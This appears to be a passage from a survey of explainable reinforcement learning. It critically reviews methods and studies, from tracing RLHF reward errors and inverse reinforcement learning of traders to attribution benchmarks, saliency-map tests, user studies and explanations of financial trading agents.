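Another way to explain a learned reward is to find the human choices that produced it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, do this for bad responses:

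1. Give the trained language model 500 new prompts, score its responses with a separate reward model, and flag those below a threshold based on human judgement. This flagged 24% to 29% of responses.
2. Describe each response by its features φ(x,y), the numbers in the last layer of the original reward model before the output. The reward is a weighted sum of these features.
3. Describe each training comparison by the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one.
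4. Find the point closest to the flagged response's features that is a weighted average of the comparisons, with no negative weights.
5. Add comparisons to the explanation one at a time, nearest to that point first, until a weighted average of those chosen equals the point exactly.

Because the reward is linear in the features, the reward at that point is the same weighted average of the comparisons' reward differences. If three comparisons have differences of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward is 1.55. The nearest comparisons alone might match the point poorly, and many different weighted averages could match it exactly, so the method chooses an exact match made from nearby comparisons.

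In one example, a user wanted to look professional for an interview at a coffee shop. The model suggested leggings or high-rise jeans with a cropped sweater or jacket. One of the comparisons this suggestion was traced to came from a conversation about comfortable casual trousers, where the preferred response recommended leggings, flared legs and a cropped jacket. That advice suited the original question but not an interview.

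Liu and colleagues reverse the reward model's training on the selected comparisons, about 2% of the total, because deleting them and retraining would take a lot of computation and could harm answers to other prompts. They then retrain the language model with the new reward on the flagged prompts and penalise changes to its responses to the rest.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's responses to those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The original models used PPO, the training algorithm from the previous section.

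| Task and model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 68.4% | 72.5% |

The penalty on other changes was essential. Without it, the corrected models beat the originals on 83% to 92% of the flagged prompts but on only 32% to 51% of all 500 prompts.

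Much of the improvement may have come from extra training in general, though Liu and colleagues take it as evidence that they found the right comparisons. In their results with the penalty, the corrected models won on 69% to 81% of flagged prompts and 62% to 79% of all prompts. This implies that they also won on roughly 60% to 78% of unflagged prompts, where the method was meant to keep responses the same. A better test would be to unlearn the same number of randomly chosen comparisons and check whether the models improve as much.

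The method also explains why a bad response has a high reward, but not why its reward is higher than a better response's. The second question is more meaningful because the Bradley–Terry formula determines only differences between rewards. We could answer it by applying steps 4 and 5 to the features of the bad response minus those of the better one, which would also match the form of the training comparisons.

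### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's actions and looks for a reward that would make them the best choices. If rewards depend only on the state, a reward r fits an observed policy π when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a

P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a contains those for taking action a in every state. (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r is the list of state values. The condition therefore means that the observed action leads to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those from any other action.

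Many rewards make the same observed behaviour optimal. Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2015), in *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, note that a reward of zero everywhere always does, since every action is then equally good. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and neither does adding the potential-based terms described in the previous section.

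More realistic alternative rewards also fit the same behavior. In the earlier example, buying beat holding by 0.8: +3.0 for price, +1.5 for the rebate, −0.5 for the fee and −3.2 for risk. A second agent's reward might omit the rebate and halve the risk penalty, which makes buying better by 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.6 = 0.9, so both agents buy. If the exchange abolished the rebate and the other values stayed the same, the first agent would hold and the second would still buy. A supervisor could tell the agents apart by their actions after the change, but not from the earlier purchase.

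Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces*, point out that several policies can fit a limited record of actions, and that several rewards can fit each policy.

Researchers add assumptions to choose among the possible rewards. An early method picks the reward that maximizes the gap in value between the observed actions and the next-best ones, while keeping the rewards small. The maximum-entropy approach assumes that an agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), where Q includes a bonus for keeping actions varied. If, in some state, a trader buys 70% of the time and holds 20% of the time, the difference between the two Q-values is ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25. This measures how strongly the trader prefers buying to holding, but doesn't show whether the preference comes from the price, the rebate or a tolerance for risk.

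### What orders reveal about traders

In simulations, researchers know the true reward and can check the answer. Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, simulated a small market with one expert agent and three other traders. In one version, the expert's reward was the number of orders it filled. In the other, the reward was a curved function that also penalised inventory:

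reward = 1 − exp( −α (orders filled − β × size of inventory) )

The constants α and β set how averse the expert is to risk. All three methods tested recovered the first reward. Only the two that allowed curved functions recovered the second, because the third assumed the reward was a weighted sum of the state's features. The researchers could calculate exactly how the market would respond to each order, which a supervisor cannot do.

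Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues used a more realistic market, a neural simulator trained on 60 days of order-book data for Tencent shares. They trained three trading agents to serve as experts, inferred a reward from each expert's actions, trained a new policy on that reward, and tested the policy on a later month. The new policies earned 48% and 51% of the two best experts' returns and 85% of the third's. Policies that imitated the experts directly earned less, at 31%, 38% and 69%.

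*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) inferred the preferences of a simulated investor in 30 large American companies. The investor's reward combined profit with an attitude to buying turbulent stocks. The learner matched the investor's return after 140 of 252 trading days, but even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the inferred reward was correct, because different rewards can lead to the same trades.

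Yang and colleagues studied real traders, using a month of records from the E-Mini S&P 500 futures market that show every order, change and cancellation, and the account responsible. They described each state by five variables: the order-book imbalance at four price levels and the trader's inventory. They divided each variable into three bands, which gave 3⁵ = 243 states. For each of the ten accounts with the most trading, they inferred a reward from each of 80 two-hour samples. They then tested whether a classifier could tell two accounts apart by their rewards.

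The classifier was right 96.5% of the time with a method that allowed for noise and incomplete records, and 60.4% of the time with a simpler linear method. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 96.5% figure is probably too high. Each sample shared an hour of trading with another from the same half-day, and the researchers split the samples at random, so the classifier had already trained on the overlapping sample for about three in four test samples.

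They also grouped the accounts by their inferred rewards. Three of the ten stood out. Their end-of-day positions varied widely, and the researchers classed them as opportunistic rather than high-frequency traders. The researchers had no true labels, so they judged the grouping against their own reading of each account's volume and positions. An earlier study, *Behavior Based Learning in Identifying High Frequency Trading Strategies* (2012), had labels and distinguished high-frequency trading from other strategies with more than 90% accuracy, but in a simulated market.

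Recognising a trading account is much easier than identifying its objective. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, and even a wrong one can be used to recognise an account, as long as the method chooses among them in the same way each time. A supervisor could use the inferred rewards to notice that an account has started trading differently, or that two accounts may be running the same program. But Yang and colleagues used the rewards only to classify and group traders, and did not establish what any of them was trying to achieve.

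## How do we know whether an explanation is right and whether it helps?

An explanation's accuracy and usefulness need separate tests. A printout of every weight in the trading agent's network would describe its policy accurately, but nobody could use it. A client might be satisfied to hear that the agent "buys when sentiment is strong", even if that were false. A computer can run many of the tests of accuracy, but only tests with people can show whether an explanation helps them.

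### Removing inputs

We can check a policy surrogate's fidelity by comparing its actions with the agent's. Attribution scores are harder to check, because nobody knows the right scores for a large network. Researchers usually remove inputs instead and see whether the agent changes its action.

Suppose the trading agent has ten inputs, and a method ranks imbalance, volatility and inventory as the most important. If the ranking is right, the agent should often change its action when we blank out those three in a thousand recorded states, and rarely when we blank out the three lowest-ranked inputs. We also need to blank out three random inputs for comparison. If the agent keeps its action in 40% of states without the top three and in 43% without a random three, the ranking is barely better than a random choice, and most of the changes in action come from damaging the state.

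Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, applied tests of this kind to seven attribution methods. They use two masking measures:

- AIM is the share of decisions that stay the same when the most important inputs are masked. Lower is better.
- AUM is the share that stay the same when the least important inputs are masked. Higher is better.

They mask an input by setting it to zero and average the results over every possible number of masked inputs. The table gives AIM and then AUM for four of the methods. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the agent's behaviour around one state. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed, trains a large set of decision trees to imitate the agent and calculates Shapley values for the trees.

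| Method | Lunar lander | Cart-pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 12%, 69% | 13%, 96% | 33%, 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 20%, 62% | 26%, 84% | 61%, 51% |
| TabularLIME | 32%, 47% | 61%, 56% | 56%, 51% |
| SARFA | 39%, 36% | 60%, 56% | 59%, 57% |

TabularSHAP had the best result in seven of the eight masking comparisons, which also included a commercial basketball game with 520 inputs. Xiong and colleagues did not report results for random removal, but a random ranking should get about the same AIM as AUM, since its "important" inputs are no different from the rest. SARFA's AIM was higher than its AUM in all three of these tasks, so by this rough comparison its rankings did no better than chance. In Flappy Bird, the same was true of every method except TabularSHAP, although the paper's text states this result the wrong way round. Methods that give negative scores also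 had an advantage, because Xiong and colleagues ranked their inputs both by score and by absolute size, and kept the better result.

### Why masking can mislead

Setting an input to zero gives the agent a specific value instead of hiding the input. In cart-pole, a pole angle of zero means the pole is upright. If the pole is already nearly upright, masking the angle hardly changes the state, and the agent will probably act as before however much it depends on the angle. The trading agent, by contrast, never encountered a price of zero in training, so its response may reflect how unfamiliar the input is rather than how important the price is.

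The result also depends on which action the network takes when most of its inputs are zero. The Flappy Bird agent flaps about once for every ten times it does nothing. If the network does nothing when most inputs are zero, about 91% of its decisions will stay the same whichever inputs are masked, compared with about 9% if it flaps. Neither figure is much evidence of which inputs mattered.

A gentler test adds a little random noise to some inputs and measures how much the network's output changes. Xiong and colleagues call the average change PGI when the noise is on the important inputs and PGU when it is on the unimportant ones, so a good ranking has a high PGI and a low PGU. For cart-pole, this test reverses the result of the masking test. TabularSHAP had a PGI of 0.45 and a PGU of 0.52, so noise had more effect on the inputs it ranked as unimportant. Integrated gradients had a PGI of 0.65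 and a PGU of 0.31.

Xiong and colleagues blame the noise test, which they consider imprecise and lacking in theoretical support. But the two tests also measure different things. Masking measures the effect of replacing an input entirely, while noise measures the network's sensitivity to small changes around the current state, which is much closer to what gradients measure. TabularSHAP may have a further disadvantage because its trees learn which action the network takes, not how steeply its outputs change. TabularLIME, which works by making small changes to the inputs, had the best result in four of the eight noise comparisons. A method can therefore do well in a test because it makes the same kind of calculation as the test.

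### Stability

If two market states are almost identical and the agent buys in both, we would expect similar explanations. Relative input stability, or RIS, measures the worst departure from this:

RIS = largest value of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ ÷ ‖(x − x′)/x‖, over states x′ close to x

Here e and e′ are the lists of scores for the states x and x′, and the double bars give the overall size of a list of changes. If both of an agent's inputs change by 1% and both scores change by 2%, the ratio is 2. Lower values mean more stable explanations. A small floor on the second term prevents division by zero when the states are the same.

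DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks, was the most stable method in three of six environments. SARFA was among the least stable in lunar lander and cart-pole, with RIS values of 6.4 and 54.2, compared with 2.6 and 21.1 for DeepSHAP. RIS values are hard to compare across tasks because they are based on percentage changes, so a negligible change in a score from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 100%.

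An explanation can also easily be stable without being right. A program that assigns a score of 1.5 to imbalance and −0.5 to volatility in every state has an RIS of zero, the best possible value, yet it uses no information about the agent. But a correct explanation may have to change abruptly. If the trading agent stops buying as soon as imbalance drops below 0.2, the reasons for its action at 0.201 and 0.199 are different. An unstable explanation is therefore a reason to examine both the agent and the method.

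The strongest evidence for TabularSHAP is that it helped engineers find a bug. NetEase had trained bots for a fighting game, and they kept making an ordinary attack twice before a special move, where an expert would attack once. Xiong and colleagues used TabularSHAP to explain the second attack and found that the main factor against the special move was an input that marked it as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error that stopped the game from registering, after the first attack, that the bot was still on the ground. After they fixed it, the bots learned the expert sequence. The repair tested the explanation in a way that no masking score can, but this is one case, and the method's developers chose it.

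### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied what researchers conclude from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that most affect an agent's output. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

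Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim based on a saliency map state which objects are highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour follows. Researchers can then change the objects and see whether the claim still holds. Atrey and colleagues did this with a version of Atari games that let them alter the game itself, for example by moving an enemy. The game then drew the new screen as usual, without the blurred or blacked-out patches that saliency methods often create.

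They tested three claims:

- In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, agents are famous for digging a tunnel through the wall and sending the ball above it. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the whole brick pattern sideways, the highlighting became weaker in some positions and stronger in others. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was.
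- In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent used it as a guide to its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The highlighting hardly changed, but the agent earned less, often because it died early. Changes in the highlighting were only weakly related to changes in reward, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.27.
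- Enemies in Amidar seemed to be highlighted more when they were close, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. In ordinary play, this pattern was clearly present for only one of the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and highlighting was close to zero for all five.

These results count more against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The Amidar agent did depend on the displayed score, as the highlighting suggested, but the maps could not show how. The agent had also never seen the score drop to zero mid-game during training, so some of the lost reward may come from that unfamiliarity. All the results come from agents trained with one algorithm on two games.

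Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them. A researcher could also use the trading agent's scores to form hypotheses and test them in a simulator. For example, if volatility has a score of −0.5, the hypothesis might be that the agent buys less often in volatile markets. The researcher could then make the simulated market more volatile and count the purchases.

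### When explainers agree

Agreement between several explanation methods is reassuring if they could have gone wrong in different ways, but many would go wrong in the same way. In XRL-Bench, integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP had similar results, and Xiong and colleagues note that all three use gradients. If all three also compared the trading agent's present state with a market of zero volatility, they could agree closely and still share any error caused by that impossible baseline.

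Atrey and colleagues repeated their Amidar experiments with three kinds of saliency map. One used gradients, one blurred parts of the screen and one masked whole objects. All three led to similar conclusions about the score and enemy distance, so comparing them would not have revealed that the original interpretations were wrong.

Disagreement between attributions is just as hard to interpret. As earlier sections showed, an input can raise the probability of an action while lowering the expected return, so two correct scores for it can have opposite signs. Agreement between an attribution and an experiment on the environment is much stronger evidence than agreement between two attributions, because the experiment doesn't depend on the same assumptions about missing inputs.

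### Saliency maps, reward bars, or both

Only 16 of the 74 papers surveyed by Milani and colleagues included a user study. One of the most informative is by Anderson and colleagues, who compared saliency maps, reward decomposition and no explanation. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a strategy game in which it had to choose, 14 times, which of four parts of the map to attack.

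At each decision, participants saw the map, predicted which target the agent would attack, and then saw its choice. One group got no explanation, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the decomposed Q-values of each action, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

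Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The corresponding difference for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Only eight people noticed the agent's exaggerated aversion to harming friendly units, and all of them had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps.

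Part of the bars' advantage comes from how the marking was done. One of the four main ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial described reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Some participants may have earned marks by repeating the tutorial.

Predictions are a better test because participants made each one before seeing the explanation for that decision, so to do well they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions. No type of explanation consistently led to better predictions than any other type or than having none, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than guessing. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. One participant with no explanation correctly reasoned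 that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to take everything into account.

The extra information also took time: the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues conclude that different decisions need different explanations and that some need none. Their results also show that people can describe an agent better without predicting it better.

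### Priorities and summaries

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested more narrowly whether people can tell which rewards an agent prioritises. The researchers trained driving agents with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping right, and Pac-Man agents with different preferences for ordinary pills, power pills and ghosts. Participants saw examples of each agent's behaviour and judged which reward in each pair the agent prioritised.

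The examples came either from a random sample of states or from HIGHLIGHTS, which picks the states where the choice of action matters most. For the driving agents, HIGHLIGHTS ranked states by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, a gap that VIPER also uses to weight its training examples. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues used the gap between the best and second-best actions, because the game has redundant actions with low Q-values that agents often ignore.

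Half the participants saw short videos of these states, and the other half saw still images with reward bars. Excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly left 127 participants for driving and 159 for Pac-Man.

Reward bars led to significantly more correct answers in both tasks, with either way of choosing states. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only when there were no reward bars. Across all agents, adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference, but it may have helped when an agent's rewards were similar in size. One driving agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and participants judged it correctly 55% of the time with both, 44% with bars alone, and 18% to 26% with videos. However, the difference between 55% and 44% is well within the margin of error.

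Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited reward bars very well. The question was which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars showed how much of each reward it expected. An auditor might instead ask whether a trading agent would still buy if the exchange abolished its rebate, which can't be determined just by finding the tallest bar.

The study also shows why we can't judge an explanation's accuracy by its usefulness. Septon and colleagues updated each reward component separately, which can produce the inconsistent Q-values described earlier. The bars helped people identify the agents' priorities, but the researchers didn't check whether the values shown were right.

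### What people report and what they can do

In Septon and colleagues' driving study, participants who saw reward bars did better than those who saw videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. If the researchers had asked only for opinions, they would have missed the benefit.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that studies too often measure only opinions, such as trust and perceived understanding. They want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people can do. Researchers could test whether someone debugging an agent can predict its next action, identify its goal, or find a change to the state that would make it act differently. For someone working alongside an agent, they could measure the team's score or how often the two get in each other's way.

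People may find the agent's next action easy to guess, and an explanation that mentions the action gives the answer away. Goals are harder to guess, but the researcher has to train a separate agent for each one. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a plain description of the agent's next action. They would also keep the opinion questions, because an explanation that makes people confident but wrong may be worse than no explanation.

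In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents: one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred participants saw explanations of single decisions and had to choose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

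| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants thought they understood the one-line description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified the agent's goal correctly only about half as often with it. They rated the forecast of rewards lowest, although it gave them their second-highest accuracy. Its advantage came almost entirely from the agent that was trying to die, the only one with negative rewards. With the forecast, participants identified that goal about half the time and the other three about as often as if they had guessed.

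SARFA did no better than guessing, although its highlighting had helped chess players solve more puzzles in the study by Puri and colleagues. Knowing which parts of a maze matter doesn't reveal the agent's goal, even though the same information about chess pieces helps someone find a good move. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about SARFA's maps, and 24% of those 188 were correct. The best explanation was a recording of the agent playing, so more elaborate methods should at least have to outperform that. Towers and colleagues note that the agents sometimes played badly and that several participants found the explanations or the task confusing, which may have lowered all the scores.

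The same caution applies to smaller studies. The eight experts who used Zhang and colleagues' causal graphs gave them average trust ratings above 4 out of 5, but they did not rate the SHAP scores they had used for comparison.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) has a more demanding design. Each participant tried both the new explanations and an existing kind. For questions about why a task had not happened, participants saw an explanation of the failure on one map and then made a prediction about another, which made it harder to succeed by repeating the explanation. They answered more questions correctly with the new explanations, which include information about how the agents depend on each other.

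### Explanations during a shared task

An accurate explanation can still fail to help people predict what the agent will do next. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people cook with an agent in the video game Overcooked. One level of the agent's policy picks a task, such as fetching an onion, and the other carries it out. The agent could therefore announce its real current task. One group of participants read the announcements as text, another heard them aloud, and a third received none.

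The groups with explanations averaged 114 points over four rounds, and the group without averaged 125, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Fernandes and Sardinha give more weight to the rate of improvement, which was 9.3 points a round with explanations and 4.6 without (p = 0.09). But these averages and slopes imply that the group without explanations rose from about 118 to 132, while the groups with them rose from about 100 to 128 and never overtook it. Their faster improvement therefore reflects a lower start. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

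The one clear effect was that people who heard the agent speak rated their bond with it lower, at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for silence. The likely reason is that the agent reconsidered its task at every step. One participant complained that it kept announcing one thing and doing another. Each announcement was true when the agent made it, but people took it as a commitment. A trading agent that reported "building a position" could mislead its users in the same way if it reconsidered the position at every tick.

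Teaching people a policy may be as hard as explaining it. In a student thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) showed 39 people how two simulated robots behaved and then asked them to predict the robots' routes in new places. Abstract shapes replaced features such as mud so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. Some practised by predicting routes, some also explained their reasoning, and some had to correct a wrong route. None of the six hypotheses was supported. The two groups that wrote explanations seemed to remember the policies better a day later, but the difference was not significant, and only 30 people returned for that test.

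Narayan's participants did best when they tried to work out the robot's rewards, such as the penalty for crossing mud, though people who reason this way may already be better at the task. This finding fits the results for reward bars, which directly show people what these participants had to infer.

### Explaining a named behaviour

Many of these disputes arise because nobody has specified exactly what the explanation should explain. "The agent aims at tunnels" could refer to one shot, a habit or the whole policy. Rachum and colleagues propose that the person asking should first define the behaviour as a number. In their framework, BXRL (behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning), a behaviour measure is any function m that takes a policy and returns a number, with higher values for policies that show more of the behaviour:

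m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies. For a trading agent, they suggest measuring how much risk it takes as the average size of its action over a fixed set of market states. If the agent's orders in four states are 2, −1, 0 and 3 units, then m = (2 + 1 + 0 + 3) / 4 = 1.5. The question "Why does it take so much risk?" becomes "Why is m as high as 1.5?"

A contrastive question can take the same form. To ask why the agent buys instead of holding in state s, we can use

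m(π) = π(buy|s) − π(hold|s)

If the agent buys with probability 0.7 and holds with probability 0.2, m is 0.5.

The measure m uses only the policy's action probabilities in the chosen states, not the results of its actions, so researchers can calculate it without running the agent. They can also calculate how m would respond to a small change in any of the network's weights. Three existing methods could then explain m with little alteration. One would find the training experiences that raised or lowered m, another would divide m among the inputs using Shapley values, and the third would look for the smallest change to the policy that brings m to a chosen level.

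Rachum and colleagues have not implemented any of the three, so there are no BXRL explanations to evaluate yet. They do show how to measure a behaviour during training. Their simulated driver first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right. It later sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra collisions. To track this change, they chose six situations in which a particular move had led to a crash two steps later, and measured how likely the driver was to make that move.

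Measuring behaviour with a number makes claims about it easier to test. If someone says that the trading agent takes large positions because volatility is low, we can raise volatility in the chosen states and see whether m falls. But the number has to capture the behaviour people care about. Rachum and colleagues give the example of overtaking. One driver may pull out 20 metres behind the car in front and another at 10 metres, so a measure based on the 20-metre state would miss the second driver's overtaking. The measure of risk appetite has a similar gap when the agent's action is an order. An agent that buys one unit ten times in a row and an agent that alternates between buying and selling one unit both score 1, but only the first ends up with ten units at risk.

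## What have these methods shown about trading agents?

Trading should be a good test of explanations, because a trader who believes a false one can lose money. In most studies so far, researchers train an agent on recorded prices, apply one or more attribution methods and interpret the resulting charts. They usually judge the agent by its Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility of the returns) and its maximum drawdown (the largest fall in the portfolio's value from an earlier peak).

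### Explaining good returns

Guan and Liu (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, asked why reinforcement learning agents earned more than ordinary forecasting models. They trained one agent with PPO and another with A2C to divide a portfolio among the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The agents learned from daily data for January 2009 to June 2020, then traded from July 2020 to September 2021 without transaction costs. Their inputs included four technical indicators for each share, which are standard formulas that summarise recent price movements. The method works as follows:

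1. Use each day's actual returns to calculate the best portfolio in hindsight, and fit a regression that relates its gains to the four indicators. This gives one reference weight per indicator.
2. Apply integrated gradients to the agent's Q-value to get four matching weights for the agent.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of weights for each day. A high correlation should mean that the agent relied on the indicators that predicted returns.
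4. Repeat step 3 with reference weights averaged over 20 days, starting with the present one, to test prediction over a longer period.

The PPO agent earned 35% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 2.11, and the A2C agent earned 34% with a ratio of 2.04. The best of four forecasting models earned 26.2% with a ratio of 1.53. Over 20 days, the average correlation was 0.09 for PPO, 0.078 for A2C, and slightly negative for all four forecasting models. Guan and Liu conclude that the agents traded better because they were better at predicting several steps ahead.

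A correlation of 0.09 is very weak, since it means one set of weights accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Each daily correlation also uses only four pairs of numbers. Successive 20-day averages share 19 of their 20 days, so the 295 trading days provide much less evidence than 295 independent observations would.

The comparison's design may also favour the agents. Guan and Liu calculate an agent's weights from regression coefficients for the present day and later days, but they calculate a forecasting model's weights from the present day alone. Because the 20-day reference also covers later days, an agent's weights could match it better even if the agent had no special foresight.

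### Explaining a forecast instead of a choice

Kumar, Vishal and Ravi (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning on Financial Stock Trading using SHAP*, used a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns Q-values, to trade individual shares from the Dow and from India's SENSEX index. They trained it on prices from January 2014 to May 2021 and tested it on the following year. The agent could only buy or sell. SHAP divided the agent's forecast of the reward among the 30 most recent days.

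This doesn't explain why the agent chose to buy instead of selling, and it explains only a small part of the forecast. For one purchase of shares in Reliance Industries, the agent forecast a reward of 774, and the day Kumar and colleagues pick out as most influential contributed 5.6. Even if all 30 days had contributed that much, they would account for only 168. The rest is the average forecast, which SHAP takes as its starting point and doesn't explain.

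Kumar and colleagues analyse ten trades and give advice on each. The agent forecast a reward of 10.7 for buying shares in the State Bank of India, but the purchase lost money, and they advise against buying. It forecast a reward of −2,822 for buying Bajaj Finance, but the purchase made money, and they advise buying. In all ten cases the advice matches the result of the trade, which a trader would not know in advance.

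The sign of the forecast matched the result in only three of the ten. The paper's own rule, which this count does not test, predicts a profit when the forecast is above its average and a loss when it is below. If that rule worked, the advice could have come from the forecasts.

### Explaining how an agent divides a portfolio

In *Explainable post hoc portfolio management financial policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent*, De-la-Rica-Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2025) trained a PPO agent to divide money among Apple, Adobe, Alibaba, Sony, Visa and cash. They trained it on prices from 2015 and 2016 and tested it on 2017. Its 20 inputs were the opening, high, low and closing prices of the five shares. They recorded the agent's inputs and allocations, fitted a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to the record, and calculated Shapley values for the forest. They also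 used LIME, which fits a simple model around one decision.

Apple's closing price ranked as the most important input, and de-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues infer that the agent used Apple as a guide to the technology sector. But the ranking comes from the forest, which is a surrogate, and they don't report how closely its allocations matched the agent's. They repeated the calculation with 50 random seeds and found almost no variation in the Shapley values. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the values could be just as stable if the forest misrepresented the agent.

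The inputs also contained information about the future. The researchers divided the prices by the closing price on the last day of the dataset, so an input of 0.5 meant that the price would double by then. An agent could learn to use this information, which a real trader would not have. Apple's high score might partly reflect the leak, and the attribution would not show whether it did.

In one example, the agent put 21% of the portfolio into Apple. The paper describes Visa's high price as contributing 1.02 to this allocation and Alibaba's closing price as contributing 0.96, which would add up to almost twice the whole portfolio. The preprint, *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent* (de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca, 2024), gives 1.02 and 0.96 as the values of the inputs, which makes more sense. Either way, there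 was little to explain, because an equal split among the six assets would have given Apple 16.7%.

De-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues imagine an investor who is puzzled that Alibaba's opening price raised the agent's allocation to Apple. The investor remembers good news about Alibaba that day and trusts the agent more as a result. This explanation comes entirely from the investor, because the agent's inputs include prices but no news. The paper reports no trading returns, so it is also unclear whether the agent deserved more trust.

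### An eleven-part reward

*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) studied the reward instead of the inputs. The agent traded euros against dollars on hourly prices from January 2022 to January 2025. Its ten actions included adding to a winning position (pyramiding) and adding to a losing one (martingale trading). The reward was a weighted sum of eleven parts. Profit after costs had a weight of 1, and the others included penalties for drawdown (0.05), pyramiding (0.05), martingale trading (0.12) and forced liquidation (2), when the broker closes a position because the account has lost too much.

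The software logs all eleven parts of the reward at every step, but the agent learns a single Q-value for their sum. The log therefore shows how much reward each part produced after a trade, but not what the agent expected from each part when it chose that trade. Comparing two actions as in the earlier section on reward decomposition would require a separate Q-value for each part. The software also limits the total reward for a step to between −1 and 1. If a liquidation counts as 1 before weighting, the agent receives only half of its penalty of 2.

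Saidd trained seven agents, starting with a reward based on profit alone and adding parts to it until the seventh agent's reward had all eleven. Martingale depth measures how far an agent added to losing positions.

| Variant | Return | Maximum drawdown | Average martingale depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (profit only) | 27.8% | 10.5% | 0.121 |
| 2 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.127 |
| 3 | 41.2% | 5.4% | 0.138 |
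| 4 | 43.2% | 5.7% | 0.144 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 4.1% | 0.156 |
| 6 | 24.6% | 7.7% | 0.089 |
| 7 (all parts) | 57.1% | 2.3% | 0.169 |

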